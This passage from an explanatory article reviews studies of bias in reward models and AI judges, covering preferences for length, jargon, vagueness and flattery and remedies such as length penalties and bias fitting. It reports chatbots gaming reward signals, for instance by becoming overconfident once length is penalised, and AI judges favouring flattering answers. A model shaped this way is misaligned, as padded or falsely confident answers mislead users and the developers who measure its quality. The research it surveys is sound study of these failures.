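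In one sample pair on jargon, the original reads "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight," and the version with jargon begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis." In a pair on vagueness, one answer makes a few specific claims and the other covers many topics superficially.

Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority decided. Paid online raters, who had to justify their choices, judged the pairs for every feature except vagueness. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about language research. They knew what they were testing and could probably recognise the vague answers, so those results are less independent.

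Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, scored the same pairs:

| Feature added | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it | Pairs on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Far less often | Over 50% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | 12.6% |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |

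The reward models favoured longer answers and answers with more jargon about 26 percentage points more often than people did. People preferred the longer answer in 30 of 89 pairs and the one with more jargon in 19 of 91, excluding ties and split votes. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

The reward models chose the version with jargon slightly less than half the time, so they showed neither a preference for jargon nor the dislike of it that people showed. Their choices on jargon were also almost useless for predicting which version people would choose in a given pair. The models and people disagreed on slightly more pairs than the 49% or so expected if their choices had been unrelated.

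People favoured structured answers as much as the reward models did. The reward models and people favoured flattering answers at similar overall rates but often disagreed about individual answers. A reward model can therefore appear to match human preferences on average and still push a chatbot towards the wrong answers.

These raters' dislike of jargon fits the earlier finding that swapping it into complete explanations makes them less satisfying to lay readers. Their dislike of length seems to conflict with studies in which people favoured longer answers, but the longer answers in those studies often contained more useful content, while these were adequate answers that had been deliberately padded. The raters also had to explain their choices, which may have made them more careful than visitors to a voting site.

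In the paper's sample pair, however, the longer answer about exercise also mentions jogging, cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. The padding therefore included extra detail and some jargon, so neither the people nor the reward models were responding to length alone.

### Where the exaggeration comes from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair had a list-like structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They conclude that reward models learn such imbalances and exaggerate them.

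That explanation works better for some features than for others. The training data slightly favoured jargon, which may have kept the reward models from learning to penalise it. But they scored the answer with jargon higher in only 47.5% of the test pairs, a smaller share than in the training data, so they did not exaggerate that imbalance. Length was related to people's choices in about the same way in the training data as in the test pairs, where people mostly preferred the shorter answer. An imbalance in the data therefore doesn't explain why the reward models favoured length. They may have relied too heavily on a small number of easy examples, as the reward models of Singhal and colleagues did.

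The paper treats the preference labels used for training as human, but they come from several datasets, and some may not have been made by people. If so, the reward models could have learned another model's preferences.

On this evidence, the reward models are more to blame for length and jargon than these raters are. That may not hold for people in general, because more hurried raters might have liked the padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured which traits the reward models would reinforce, but they did not train a chatbot to see how it would change.

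### AI judges that stand in for people

Researchers often save time and money by asking a language model to choose the better answer, but these AI judges can have biases of their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same pairs. The models chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They also disagreed with people a great deal about length and vagueness.

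A preference for long answers may really be a preference for information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality a judge perceives into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness, and doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

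With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones, but length alone did not explain the results. When the researchers pasted the same answer three times in a row, it lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also did badly.

The preference can still do harm. Hu and colleagues measured information by how unpredictable the text was given the question, and false details can be as unpredictable as true ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of pairs in which the more informative answer was wrong to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than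 guessing. A judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would have scored 68% and 50%, so the real judges may have been doing something similar.

AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has an AI judge compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Its *length-controlled* score removes the estimated effect of length on the judge's choices, much as Arena's style control does for votes. Hu and colleagues report that this score agrees better with human preferences than the raw one. They propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which avoids the need for an estimate. Like style control, both methods can remove some of the credit for useful detail.

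Newer judges still rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after the researchers accounted for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, doubling the length of the chatbot's replies was associated with a gain of 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

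These are large differences in a ranking with only eight places. The first is about as large as the judges' favouritism towards their own answers, which they ranked 1.22 places better than other judges did. But the researchers did not lengthen any answers, so the longer ones may have been more complete, which was one of the criteria. Doctors have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear how much of the preference was justified. The preference is harder to justify in another experiment that Ansari and colleagues cite, where some AI judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions.

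### Balancing the data and penalising length

One remedy is to remove pairs from the training data until longer and shorter answers win equally often, but Singhal and colleagues had mixed results with it. It worked very well on Stack, where the chatbot's answers fell to 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and beat the normally trained chatbot's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed (0.62, down from 0.67), and the chatbot won only 44% of comparisons with the normally trained one. Balancing the number of wins doesn't stop a reward model from relying on length if the easiest pairs still favour longer answers.

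Bharadwaj and colleagues added new training pairs instead. They took pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that had lost. The reward model then saw examples in which the answer with the feature was worse. Between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per feature were enough to change its preferences:

| Feature | Change in how often reward models preferred it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
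|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

The remedy worked for jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models chose the longer answer less often but did not clearly agree with people more, so they may have started rejecting some of the longer answers that people liked. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed, which is reassuring, but the test may not show whether a chatbot trained with these reward models would leave out useful detail.

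A *length penalty*, which subtracts points for every extra word or token, is simpler still. When Singhal and colleagues tried one, training failed on two of their three datasets because the reward stopped rising. On RLCD the answers became shorter, but the AI judges preferred them to the normally trained chatbot's answers only 44% of the time.

### Correcting the reward model

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that their reward model's scores rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly. A fixed penalty does not fit this curve, because it is based on the assumption that each extra word raises the reward by the same amount. The researchers trained a small network to learn the curve, then retrained the reward model so that its scores no longer followed it.

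They compared this method with a normal reward model, a length penalty and ODIN, an earlier method that scores length and quality separately. Each reward model picked the best of eight answers from the same chatbot. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the picked answers to the chatbot's usual ones, after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Agreed with people when they chose the longer answer | Agreed with people when they chose the shorter answer | Average length picked (tokens) | Wins |
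|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80.7% | 56.9% | 148 | 68.3% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 144 | 69.2% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 115 | 71.4% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 125 | 72.6% |

The corrected model picked shorter answers and won slightly more often. Training a chatbot with it cut the average answer from 254 to 174 tokens and raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%.

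The correction made the model wrong more often when people had chosen the longer answer, as the first column of figures shows. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model has merely stopped using a shortcut. This is partly right, since a model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% in these cases. But people may have chosen some of those answers for their useful detail, and the test can't separate those choices from the rest. The researchers acknowledge that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so a reward unrelated to length may not be the right goal.

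Developers of reward models now advertise resistance to such biases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced models trained on 26 million selected pairs of answers and reported leading results on seven tests, including tests of correctness and resistance to style biases. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several reward models still gave higher rewards to longer answers, with correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37, even though some of them had training meant to remove length bias. Part of that correlation may reflect longer answers that were actually better.

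### When one bias replaces another

Removing one cue can make a chatbot rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues used a Skywork-V2 reward model to train a small Llama model with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the chatbot express more confidence and answer fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its score on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

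The researchers' explanation is that when a chatbot can no longer earn reward through length, training favours other features that the reward model scores highly, such as confidence. Shorter answers may also leave less room for expressing doubts and working out the answer. Either way, replacing length with confidence could be bad for readers, since people in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues trusted answers more when the wording was confident.

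Developers may not notice the problem if they test the corrected reward model only on a fixed set of answers. Training changes how the chatbot writes, so it may start producing very confident answers that were rare or absent in the test set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on such a fixed set can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias, replaced it with another or went too far. They recommend checking the answers the chatbot writes after training, and measuring correctness, confidence and flattery as well as length. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough of this evidence reported to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.
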